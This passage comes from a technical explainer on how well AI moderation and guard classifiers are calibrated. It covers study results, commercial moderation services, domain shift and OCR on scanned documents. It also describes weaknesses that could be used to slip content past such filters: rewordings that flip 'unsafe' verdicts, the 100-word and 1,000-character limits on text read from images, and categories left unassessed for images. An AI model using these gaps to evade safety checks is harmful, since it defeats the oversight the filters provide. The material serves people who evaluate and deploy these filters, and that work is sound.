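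Pinneri and Louizos then reworded a large set of responses and rescored them with six guard models. Between 36 and 75 per cent of the responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1 per cent of those it had confidently rated safe had a rewording that it rated unsafe. The figures for unsafe ratings probably overstate the problem, because one changed verdict in a set of rewordings was enough to count. The same small language model also wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept their meaning. Even so, a confident "unsafe" rating clearly didn't guarantee a stable verdict. Training the guards to score rewordings alike also reduced their ECE by up to 40 per cent.

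### Scoring the text under each label

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that overconfidence comes from the way developers train guards. An ordinary guard learns to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and any phrase that separates the two classes in the training data will do. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, reverses the task and estimates how likely the text itself would be under each label:

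$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

LLaDA-Guard uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words from the context on both sides instead of writing from left to right. The system gives the model the label "unsafe" and the passage with about 15 per cent of its tokens hidden, then records the probability the model assigns to the hidden tokens. It does this for three random selections of tokens, then repeats it all with the label "safe". If the text is easier to reconstruct under "unsafe", $s$ is positive and the score is above 0.5. The conversion from $s$ to a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is rarely true in practice.

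This could improve calibration because every part of the text contributes to the score. An alarming phrase raises it, but the surrounding words can lower it again. Lek and colleagues illustrated the difference by revealing prompts to several guards a tenth at a time. Ordinary guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually. However, if several words carry the same clue, adding up the evidence this way may count that clue more than once and make the score too extreme.

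They also attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, 250 times, and had each guard judge the response. When the prompt was unsafe, the share of responses rated unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It rose by less than 1 point for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, two ordinary guards that use separate instructions for prompts and responses. Better instructions can therefore fix this fault without a new kind of model.

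LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 models tested, at 0.0875 across seven datasets. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best on average at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE was 0.138, and it reached 0.269 on OpenAI's dataset. Some of Qwen3Guard's error may come from a difference in policy, since Lek and colleagues used its strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe.

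Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all items that a model gets wrong with more than 90 per cent confidence. LLaDA-Guard did well on this measure and Qwen3Guard much worse. The measure is closer than the ECE to what a deployer fears, but it combines confident misses with confident false alarms. Like the ECE, it can also look good despite misses when harmful items are rare.

Another of their measures, the negative log-likelihood, averages $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the ECE does. A harmful message scored at 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum being averaged and one scored at 0.0001 adds 9.2, though the two affect the ECE almost equally. Llama Guard 4's ECE of 0.127 was slightly lower than Qwen3Guard's, but its negative log-likelihood was 1.69, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3Guard, so it must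 have made some of its mistakes with near-total confidence.

It isn't clear how much of LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes from scoring the text under each label. Llama Guard 3, which predicts a verdict in the ordinary way, came close with an average ECE of 0.095. Lek and colleagues also tested the ordinary method on LLaDA-Guard, using the same weights, and found that it classified less well. They didn't report the ECE for that version, which would settle the question. Half of LLaDA-Guard's training objective is also conventional, since it directly rewards the model for giving the correct label a high probability.

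### The same models measured twice

Both Liu and colleagues and Lek and colleagues tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on datasets with the same names, and both calculated the ECE from confidence in the label. Their results differ considerably:

| Dataset | WildGuard (Liu) | WildGuard (Lek) | Llama Guard 3 (Liu) | Llama Guard 3 (Lek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.338 | 0.206 | 0.139 | 0.071 |
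| ToxicChat | 0.198 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| XSTest | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.139 | 0.077 |
| BeaverTails | 0.232 | 0.127 | 0.323 | 0.266 |

Lek and colleagues report a lower ECE in every case, often by about half. The difference could come from the instructions given to the models, how the researchers read the label tokens, or the number of bins. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues' results put both models below the usual 0.10 limit, while the other team's put both above it. Both teams found WildGuard's largest error on OpenAI's dataset and Llama Guard 3's on BeaverTails. A deployer can't rely on a published ECE unless the deployed system computes its scores in the same way.

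### Misses and false alarms

These averages don't show whether a model's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms, which Hu designed Safety-Flag to measure. Every model gets the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, and roughly half the items are harmful. General-purpose models answer A to flag an item or B not to flag it, and their confidence is the probability of the letter they chose. The six main general-purpose models all date from before 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

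Among the five models that Hu ranked, the ECE over all items ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. All five were overconfident, though a simple correction reduces the error. Separate errors for harmful and harmless items are more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were 0.030 and 0.730 respectively. The model flagged 92 per cent of harmful items and 85 per cent of harmless ones, and the published figures imply an average confidence of roughly 0.9 on both. That confidence matched its accuracy on harmful items, but it was right on only 15 per cent of harmless ones.

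OLMo had the opposite problem, with an error of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. It missed 54 per cent of the harmful items, a larger share than any other ranked model. It also had the lowest ECE of those models, so a deployer who chose by ECE would have picked it.

OLMo's calibration advantage would be larger on realistic traffic, where harmful items are rarer. If only one item in 100 were harmful and the items were otherwise of the same kind, OLMo's ECE would be about 0.06 and Llama's about 0.72, but OLMo would still miss more than half of the harmful items.

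OLMo's overall figure also combines very different benchmark results. Its ECE was 0.039 on Aegis but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94 per cent of harmful items.

Some of these errors depend on how Hu asked the question. Swapping the letters, so that A meant "do not flag", reduced Llama's false alarms on XSTest from 97 to 33 per cent. On a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo missed 80 per cent of the immoral actions before the swap and flagged 73 per cent of the acceptable ones after it. Hu also asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. These stated scores were better calibrated than the letter probabilities for all six models, and Llama's ECE fell to 0.189.

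Hu's comparison with dedicated guards left out the moral-judgement benchmark, which is outside what guards are meant to detect:

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose average and raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed far more harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a low score may just mean the harm is outside its policy. WildGuard and Aegis Guard have the best figures, but their training data overlaps with the benchmarks that share their names. Without the overlapping results, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still well below the general-purpose average.

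Hu also tested a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, but could not calculate its ECE from token probabilities because OpenAI's service doesn't reveal them.

### What commercial services publish

When OpenAI launched the current model for its moderation service in 2024, it listed "calibrated scores" among the improvements. The announcement gives results from a test in 40 languages as AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful items caught). It includes no ECE or reliability diagram.

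OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) has the same gap. It gives an AUPRC for each of the thirteen categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The results date from the model's release in September 2024 and cover only text, although the model also scores images in six categories.

Like the AUROC, the AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. It tends to be higher when harmful items are more common in the test set, so the figures for different categories aren't directly comparable. The figures show that the model separates sexual content well in OpenAI's test, but not what share of messages scored 0.8 are sexual.

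OpenAI could easily fill this gap, because calculating an ECE requires the same data as calculating an AUPRC, a score and a correct label for each item. Outsiders could also run the test, since the service is free and OpenAI has released a labelled dataset, the one on which the guard models above performed so differently. They would need to check that its labels match the current categories, and the results might be too favourable if the model had been trained on this public dataset.

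No published independent audit appears to report the ECE of a commercial moderation service. Liu and colleagues left these services out of their audit. *Lost in Moderation* sent more than five million queries to five services, but it mainly reports misses and false alarms, which don't measure the gap between score and frequency. It found, for example, that the services often relied on words for identity groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They also flagged too much speech that opposed hatred and missed hatred expressed without slurs. The reliance on identity words resembles the guards' dependence on single words, and it gives some reason to doubt that a service's scores mean the same thing for every group.

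### Tests of graded severity

It seems no one outside Microsoft has tested whether content its service scores as a 4 matches Microsoft's definition of that severity level. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guard model, included Microsoft's service in a comparison. The service returned whole numbers rather than probabilities, so the researchers tried every threshold from 1 to 6 and kept the one that worked best on each dataset. This shows how well the levels can separate safe from unsafe content, but not whether each level is correct.

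The closest independent test of graded severity uses OpenAI's scores, which aren't meant to measure severity. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist sorted them into four levels: indirect mentions of suicide, passive thoughts of it, active thoughts with signs of preparation, and attempts or immediate danger. The paper compares these levels with OpenAI's self-harm scores, divided into four ranges.

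The service separated the two upper levels from the two lower ones with an F1 of 0.860. That is only 0.073 higher than the F1 from calling every post severe (0.787), because 335 of the posts were in the upper levels. When the service sorted posts into all four levels, its average F1 was only 0.395. It put 69 of the 123 posts about active thoughts in the highest level, and 21 of the 54 about passive thoughts.

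These results show that a confidence score is a poor guide to how urgently someone needs help, but not that OpenAI's scores are miscalibrated. A post about passive thoughts of suicide may well belong in the self-harm category, in which case a score of 0.9 is reasonable. Better cut-off points might improve the result, since Krishnan and colleagues chose theirs by eye from the same posts. One psychiatrist supplied all the reference labels, though two others labelled a sample of 20, and all three were within one level of each other.

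On a second set, which contained 405 single sentences written by clinicians, the F1 for separating the upper from the lower severity levels fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Some of that drop could come from a different mix of severities, but Krishnan and colleagues attribute it to the service overrating the severity of milder statements. Both sets were English text about suicide, and the most obvious difference was that the first contained long personal posts and the second short, clean sentences.

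## Why can a change of domain break calibration?

Calibration depends on the domain as well as the classifier. Scores that match how often chat messages are harmful can be badly wrong on other material, even if the model and the threshold stay the same.

Suppose a developer tunes a classifier on chat data in which 20 per cent of messages are harmful, and its scores are calibrated there. An insurer then uses it to screen the files that customers upload, such as claim forms, repair bills, medical reports and photos of injuries. Statisticians distinguish three ways in which the files can differ from the chat:

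| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the insurer's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance that a given input is harmful | Forms and medical reports replace short, informal messages |
| Label shift | The base rate | What harmful items look like, and what harmless items look like | One file in 100 is harmful, against one chat message in five |
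| Concept shift | The chance that a given input is harmful | Possibly the inputs themselves | A photo of a wound supports a claim, where in chat it was meant to shock |

Most real changes of domain combine these, but each breaks calibration in its own way. Only label shift has a simple correction.

### When harm becomes rarer or more common

The correction is easiest to derive with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, and a base rate of 20 per cent to odds of 0.25. With $s$ for the score and $\pi$ for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

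$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful items get this score than harmless ones do. Label shift changes only $\pi$, so the likelihood ratio cancels when we divide the equation for the new domain by the one for the old:

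$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

For a score of 0.8 on the chat data, the likelihood ratio is 4 divided by 0.25, or 16. If 1 per cent of the insurer's files are harmful, the base-rate odds are 1/99 and the new odds are 16/99. A file scored at 0.8 therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of being harmful. The table gives the same calculation for other scores, and for a domain where harm is more common than in the chat data:

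| Score | Chance of harm at a 1% base rate | At 20% (chat) | At 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 50% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 99% | 99.5% |

The move from 20 to 35 per cent comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practical handbook that gives the same correction in logarithms and applies it to a wave of unsafe social media posts. The scores understate harm in those posts and overstate it in the insurer's files. The insurer would need a score of 0.99 to be as sure that a file is harmful as it is about a chat message that scores 0.8.

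Label shift doesn't change how well the classifier ranks items, or the share of harmful items it misses at a given threshold, but it does change the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose the classifier catches 70 per cent of harmful items and flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 chat messages, 2,000 of them harmful, it flags 1,400 harmful and 160 harmless ones, so 90 per cent of the flagged messages are harmful. Among 10,000 files, 100 of them harmful, it flags 70 harmful and 198 harmless ones, so the share falls to 26 per cent.

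Some scores have a base rate of harm built into their formula. The formula for LLaDA-Guard, the model from Lek and colleagues, uses a base rate of one half, so a score of 0.8 means a likelihood ratio of 4. In a domain where the base rate is 1 per cent, the same score means about a 4 per cent chance of harm.

The correction assumes that harmful files have the same distribution of scores as harmful chat messages, and that harmless files have the same distribution as harmless chat messages. The insurer's files probably don't meet this condition, because many harmless ones describe injuries in detail. If a score of 0.8 is eight times as common among harmless files as among harmless chat messages, the likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 2, and the chance that a file with that score is harmful is 2 per cent instead of 14.

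Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested a version of the correction that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. They used language models that judge whether an answer is correct, which raises the same calibration problem as judging harm. Under an artificial, pure label shift, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On real changes of task, such as from mathematics to summarisation, it made the scores worse in 49 per cent of cases. Each estimate used only 16 scores, so noise, rather than a false assumption, may explain some of the failure.

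### When the inputs look different

Covariate shift would not break the calibration of a model that gave every input its true probability of harm. Each input scored at 0.8 would have an 80 per cent chance of being harmful, so on average 80 per cent of any group of such inputs would be harmful. Replacing chat slang with claim forms would change which inputs scored 0.8, but not how often those inputs were harmful.

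A calibrated classifier can fall well short of this, because calibration only requires the score to be right on average. Suppose the classifier gives 0.8 to any text with violent words in it, and that these texts are of two kinds:

| Texts scored at 0.8 | Chance of harm | Share in chat | Share in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent words aimed at someone | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Violent words in an account of events | 20% | 20% | 80% |
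| All texts scored at 0.8 | | 80% harmful | 35% harmful |

The chance of harm for each kind of text is the same in both domains. The score is no longer calibrated because the classifier gives both kinds the same score, and their proportions have changed. A classifier that scored them separately, at 0.95 and 0.2, would have stayed calibrated.

Afrin and Shihab produced the same contrast with data simulated from their judges' scores. They used Platt scaling, a standard adjustment that fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. When the curve could follow the true relationship, a change in the mix of scores did no harm. The Brier score was 0.232, compared with 0.234 when they fitted the curve with exact knowledge of the new mix. They then made the true probability drop from 75 to 25 per cent once the score rose above its median, a pattern the curve could not represent. When the old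 domain had mostly high scores and the new one had mostly low scores, the Brier score was 0.324, compared with 0.257 with exact knowledge of the mix.

Real classifiers are imperfect in this way because they rely on shortcuts such as alarming words, as the guard models did on chat text. In an example from *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a user asks for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. A detector that reads Llama-3-8B's internal activations flagged this request, although the model itself answered it. Lek and colleagues found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse a guard model's classification.

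In chat, a word like "murder" may be a useful clue that a message is harmful. Relying on such words produces false alarms in an insurer's files, where "fatal", "assault" and "laceration" are routine. It can also lead a classifier to confidently miss a threat in a polite business letter, which may contain none of the cues that mark threats in chat.

### When the right verdict changes

A photo of an open wound might break a chat service's rules if someone sends it to frighten another user, but the same photo is ordinary evidence in an injury claim. Because the pixels are identical, the classifier gives both copies the same score, which can't be right for both.

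Language can shift in the same way. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions negative words that become slang for something positive. Policies differ too, even between safety benchmarks. Of the seven that Hu combined, BeaverTails counts a response as unsafe if it fits any of 14 harm categories, while another labels whether an action is immoral. There is no reason to expect a classifier calibrated to one of these standards to be calibrated to the other.

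Often the missing information is context. If the classifier's input showed that the wound photo was attached to an injury claim, the classifier could in principle learn a separate verdict for claims. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides shifts into parts that a model can and can't observe, and argues that standard corrections deal only with the observable parts. Its own method bounds how badly a model could perform, given an assumption about how strongly the unobserved factors matter.

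### Why no method can guarantee calibration without labels

Afrin and Shihab use two imaginary domains to prove that unobserved differences limit every method for adjusting the scores. In an insurance version of their example, two insurers receive exactly the same kind of photo, but a quarter of the photos are harmful by the first insurer's standards and three quarters are by the second's. A method can use the labelled chat data and an unlimited number of photos, but not the insurers' verdicts on those photos.

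The method receives the same information in both cases, so it must produce the same score, $q$. Its calibration error is $|q - 0.25|$ at the first insurer and $|q - 0.75|$ at the second. Both errors are 0.25 if $q$ is 0.5, and changing $q$ to reduce one error increases the other, so the error is always at least 0.25 at one of the insurers. If all the photos were harmless at the first insurer and all were harmful at the second, this minimum would rise to 0.5.

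More data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does a better model, because the two insurers differ only in the verdicts. Calibration may still hold in a new domain, but the proof shows that nobody can guarantee it without labels or assumptions.

Even knowing the base rate isn't always enough to tell whether scores are calibrated. In another of Afrin and Shihab's examples, half the items score 0.25 and half score 0.75. These scores are exactly right in one domain, but in the other, items scored at 0.25 are positive 75 per cent of the time and items scored at 0.75 only 25 per cent of the time. Both domains have a base rate of 50 per cent and an average score of 0.5, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 0.5 in the second. An insurer that monitored only the average score and the total number of harmful files could not tell the two domains apart.

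A developer without labels for the new files can still correct the scores by making an assumption about what changed. If only the base rate has changed, the odds correction works. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer can use labelled chat messages instead, giving more weight to those that resemble the files. This weighting requires some overlap between the domains. In Afrin and Shihab's real changes of task, a simple text classifier could typically tell the old inputs from the new ones perfectly, so there were no similar inputs to give more weight to. An insurer would probably have the same problem, since few chat messages look like a claim form.

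### From Ovadia's experiment to current models

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They trained image classifiers on standard photo collections and then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The correct labels stayed the same, so this was covariate shift. They also trained a text classifier on ten newsgroups and tested it on ten others, and they replaced random categories in a set of 37 million online ad records.

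The study compared each model's ordinary confidence scores with those from several methods meant to improve them. One was temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant chosen on familiar data. Another was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained models.

Accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores got worse for every method as the shift increased. Good calibration on familiar data didn't usually predict good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on undistorted images, but the error rose sharply as distortion increased. On the ad data, the scaled scores became worse than the unscaled ones. Ensembles performed best overall under shift, and an ensemble of five models gave most of the benefit.

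Newer image classifiers complicate this result. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error still generally rose with shift, but less in larger models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones. On a new set of photos collected to match the original benchmark, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones.

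Much of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. The recent models were underconfident on familiar photos, and shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence, so it no longer offset the effect of shift. Under the most severe distortions, one recent model's ECE was 0.034 higher with scaling than without. The recent models' advantage also didn't carry over reliably to biomedical images.

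*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines calibration in eight image tasks under real changes, such as a different scanner, hospital or country. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. However, methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on data from the original domain.

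For vision-language models, the main finding from 2019 still seems to hold. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models on medical images with seven calibration methods. Calibration mostly worsened when the images came from another source. They also ranked the methods by ECE on familiar images and again on shifted ones. Over 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.06, so a method's rank on familiar images was almost no help in predicting its rank on shifted ones.

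The most direct evidence on moderation comes from Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They asked seven open vision-language models whether inputs were safe, chose a prompt and an adjustment for each model on one benchmark, UnsafeBench, and applied both unchanged to another, HoliSafe-Bench. The results are averages over the seven models, with thresholds that Weng and colleagues set to flag 5 per cent of safe training items:

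| Measure | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ECE after adjustment | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Safe items flagged, without adjustment | 5.9% | 16.2% |
| Safe items flagged, after adjustment | not given | 19.5% |

Label shift can't explain much of this. About 40 per cent of the training items were unsafe, against 43 per cent on HoliSafe-Bench, and correcting the odds for that difference would raise a score of 0.8 only to about 0.82. But the question also changed, because the models judged a single piece of content on UnsafeBench and an image together with a user's request on HoliSafe-Bench. The result therefore probably combines covariate and concept shift, much as a move from chat to claim files would. On HoliSafe-Bench, three of the seven models did no better, by negative log-likelihood, than a constant score of 0.403.

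*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found an even larger failure in detectors that read the internal representations of two families of vision-language models. With a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms on one dataset, false alarms on another averaged 35 and 34 per cent for the two families and reached 79 per cent in the worst case. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples from the new dataset brought false alarms back to about 5 per cent, but the detectors then caught only 13 and 7 per cent of the harmful items, so they were also poor at ranking harmful items above harmless ones.

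In other cases, a change of domain shifts the scores but preserves their ranking. *Baszta* (2026) tests its Polish safety classifier on text from a new domain. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier's F1 averaged over categories was 0.178, and adjusting the scores with Platt scaling raised it only to 0.218. Choosing a separate threshold for each category on the new data raised it to 0.603. That last figure is optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same items used for the test, but the scores clearly still contained information that a threshold of 0.5 discarded.

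Larger language models may give more accurate scores on new tasks, but a change of domain can still break their calibration. Afrin and Shihab's eight smallest judges had an average Brier score of 0.414 on new tasks, where lower is better. Four larger judges averaged 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model they tested, averaged 0.232. But applying a Platt curve fitted on another task made the scores worse on average for both the four larger judges and Claude. It improved the small judges' scores on average, but made them worse in 34 per cent of cases.

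Training a model to state its confidence accurately can improve calibration outside the training domain. *CALIBER* (2026) trained on mathematics questions and improved calibration on graduate-level science questions and trivia, though errors remained. However, in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the method had a low ECE on familiar questions but did worse than raw token probabilities when transferred between sets of mathematics problems.

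### When the severity scale doesn't fit

A change in how common each severity level is can alter what a level means, just as label shift alters a probability. Suppose a classifier rates an item 4 if raters would put it at level 4 in 60 per cent of cases, at level 2 in 5 per cent and at level 6 in 20 per cent, and never if they would put it at 0. In chat, 10 per cent of items belong at level 2, 10 per cent at level 4 and 2 per cent at level 6. In the insurer's files, only 1 per cent belong at level 4, and the shares at 2 and 6 are the same as in chat. The items that the classifier rates 4 then divide as follows:

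| Level given by raters | Chat | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 33% |
| 4 | 87% | 40% |
| 6 | 6% | 27% |

This calculation assumes that raters can still tell which level a file belongs at, but in a new domain the rubric may not let them. Microsoft's level 4 for violence covers both threats and moderately gory descriptions, which makes some sense in chat, where gore and hostility often go together. In an insurer's files, either can appear without the other, as in a surgeon's gory report on a crushed hand or a letter threatening a claims handler with "we know where your daughter goes to school."

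A rater who judges severity by explicitness will rate the report above the letter, while one who judges by expected harm will do the opposite. If the classifier learned to rank by explicitness, the insurer can't correct the ranking by treating every 4 as a 2, or by any other adjustment that keeps the levels in the same order. Agreement between raters wouldn't show which ranking is right, because they could all apply the chat rubric consistently and still rate the report as worse.

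Many evaluations would not reveal this problem, because they reduce severity to a yes-or-no label. ToxiGen, one of the benchmarks Hu used, has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the items rated 3. That is reasonable for a test of binary decisions, but it removes the borderline items, where a poorly fitting rubric would probably show first. Afrin and Shihab likewise limit their theory to yes-or-no outcomes and note that graded scores need their own calibration targets. The insurer therefore has to decide what a 4 should mean for a claim file before measuring how often the classifier gets it right.

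## What happens when the text arrives as a scanned document?

A scanned page is an image of text, and deployers usually moderate it in one of two ways. They either use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the image into machine-readable text and then run a text classifier, or they send the image directly to a classifier that accepts images. Either way, some of the text can be lost before the classifier assigns a score, and the loss is rarely visible in the score.

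Suppose the insurer receives a scanned letter of about 500 words, or 3,000 characters. The writer complains about a late payment for three paragraphs, then tells the claims handler in the fourth, "we know where your daughter goes to school."

### Sending the page as an image

OpenAI's moderation service accepts the page as an image but checks images for only six of its thirteen categories: violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three kinds of self-harm. Threatening harassment, the category that fits the letter best, is one of the seven text-only categories, so the service returns a 0 for it without assessing the page. The violence category applies to images, but OpenAI's guide doesn't say whether the classifier reads the words in them.

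An unassessed category can have a nonzero score, so looking for zeros can miss it. In the guide's sample output for the war-film frame, threatening harassment has a score of 0.0022 although the service didn't assess it. Sexual content, which the service did assess, has a lower score of about 0.0000002. The reliable sign is the list of input types that comes with each score, which is empty here for the seven text-only categories. A deployer should treat a score with an empty list as missing, or send the recognised text along with the image so that every category applies.

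Amazon's Bedrock filter evaluates only the first 100 words of the text in an image, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. That is a fifth of the insurer's letter, and the threat comes later. Image checking is also off until the deployer turns it on. Each category then has one filter strength for both text and images, so a setting the insurer chose for chat messages also applies to scanned pages.

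Microsoft offers a service that analyses an image and its text together. The deployer has to switch on OCR in the request, and the service then recognises at most 1,000 characters in the image, about a third of the insurer's letter, and cuts off the rest. The output contains only category names and severity levels, so the deployer can't tell from a 0 whether the service read the whole page or only a third of it.

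Microsoft's sample request for this service pairs an image with the sentence "I want to kill you", and the sample response rates hate at level 2 and violence at level 0. The response may be an illustration rather than real output. But Microsoft's 2024 *Transparency Note* describes the combined service as scanning only for hate, while the newer instructions list all four categories. A deployer should test whether the service now detects violence before relying on a violence score of 0.

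The same note gives a limit of 1,000 characters for plain text, which is out of date. The reference page for Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* allows 10,000 characters per request, as does a guide from Defra, the UK's environment department. The insurer could therefore run its own OCR and submit the whole letter as text. The limits compare as follows:

| What the deployer sends | Text the service can evaluate |
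|---|---|
| Page image to OpenAI | Not stated; seven categories unassessed |
| Page image to Bedrock | First 100 words |
| Page image to Microsoft's combined service, with OCR on | 1,000 characters |
| Recognised text to Microsoft's text service | 10,000 characters per request |

Microsoft also warns in the note that the service may miss content in edited images or images that are "not clearly discernible." Faxes and faint photocopies seem to fit the latter description. Microsoft advises keeping text short because fewer characters give a more accurate result, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy falls with length. A text within the limit may therefore still get a less reliable score than a chat message.

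### Errors in reading the page

Running OCR first avoids the limits on text in images, but the classifier then scores the OCR output, including any errors. Stamps, handwriting, faint print and columns can all cause them. Some pipelines also discard words recognised with low confidence. *Memes in the Wild* (2021), for example, kept only words with at least a 50 per cent probability of correct identification. If a typed letter of complaint had a threat handwritten in the margin, that rule could remove the threat before the classifier scored the letter.

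Small error rates matter when the harm is in a single sentence. The threat in the insurer's letter is 35 letters long. If the software reads each letter correctly 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole sentence right 70 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, this falls to 17 per cent. The classifier won't necessarily miss the threat when the sentence is misread, because classifiers can often cope with a wrong letter or two.

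Some evidence suggests that OCR errors do little harm to text classification in general. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) cites an earlier finding that up to 40 per cent noise did no harm. This finding probably applies better to sorting documents by topic than to detecting threats. A report on shipping mentions ships, ports and cargo many times, so a classifier can miss several of those words and still identify the topic.

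Language models can be more fragile. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) compared models on OCR text and on hand-corrected versions of the same text in four languages. Results worsened steeply as OCR quality fell, and simple word-based models often held up better than transformers, the type of model behind current guards. However, the transformers that did worse on small datasets were trained from scratch, while guard models start from far more training data. The study also didn't test any classifier of harmful content.

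The most relevant evidence on harm comes from old books and newspapers. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) took a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text and ran it on a sample from Common Corpus, a large public-domain collection. Much of it dates from the 18th and 19th centuries, and much of it comes from OCR. The classifier generalised very poorly. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

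The meaning of capital letters changes with the domain. In an online comment they often indicate shouting, in a newspaper they indicate a headline, and on a claim form they may only show that the customer followed the instruction to use block capitals. A classifier that treats capitals as shouting would raise false alarms on scanned newspapers and forms even if the OCR were perfect.

Arnett and colleagues' sample differs from web text in age and genre as well as OCR damage, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from OCR. They cite a 2023 study by Borenstein and colleagues, which found that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate. No published study appears to measure how the calibration of a current moderation classifier changes as OCR gets worse.

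Speech transcripts offer a rough comparison, because speech recognition can also introduce errors before the text reaches the classifier. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) scored automatic transcripts before and after annotators corrected them. The corrections improved overall performance slightly but had almost no effect on false alarms for speech that mentioned identity groups. Those false alarms came from the classifier rather than the transcription. OCR may do more damage than speech recognition, since it often turns a word into a non-word, whereas speech recognition tends to substitute another real word.

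Sometimes OCR finds no text. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* shows a document so dark that the software detected no words. If a pipeline passes the empty result to a guard model, the model will still return a score, as the guards did when Liu and colleagues gave them a blank prompt. The insurer could avoid this by checking how much text the OCR software found and holding back pages with little or none.

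### Long documents

A chat message usually fits into one request, but a long file often doesn't. The usual solution is to split the file into passages, score each one and give the document the highest score. Using the highest score is sensible because one threat is enough to make a letter threatening, but it also gives a harmless document many chances to trigger a false alarm.

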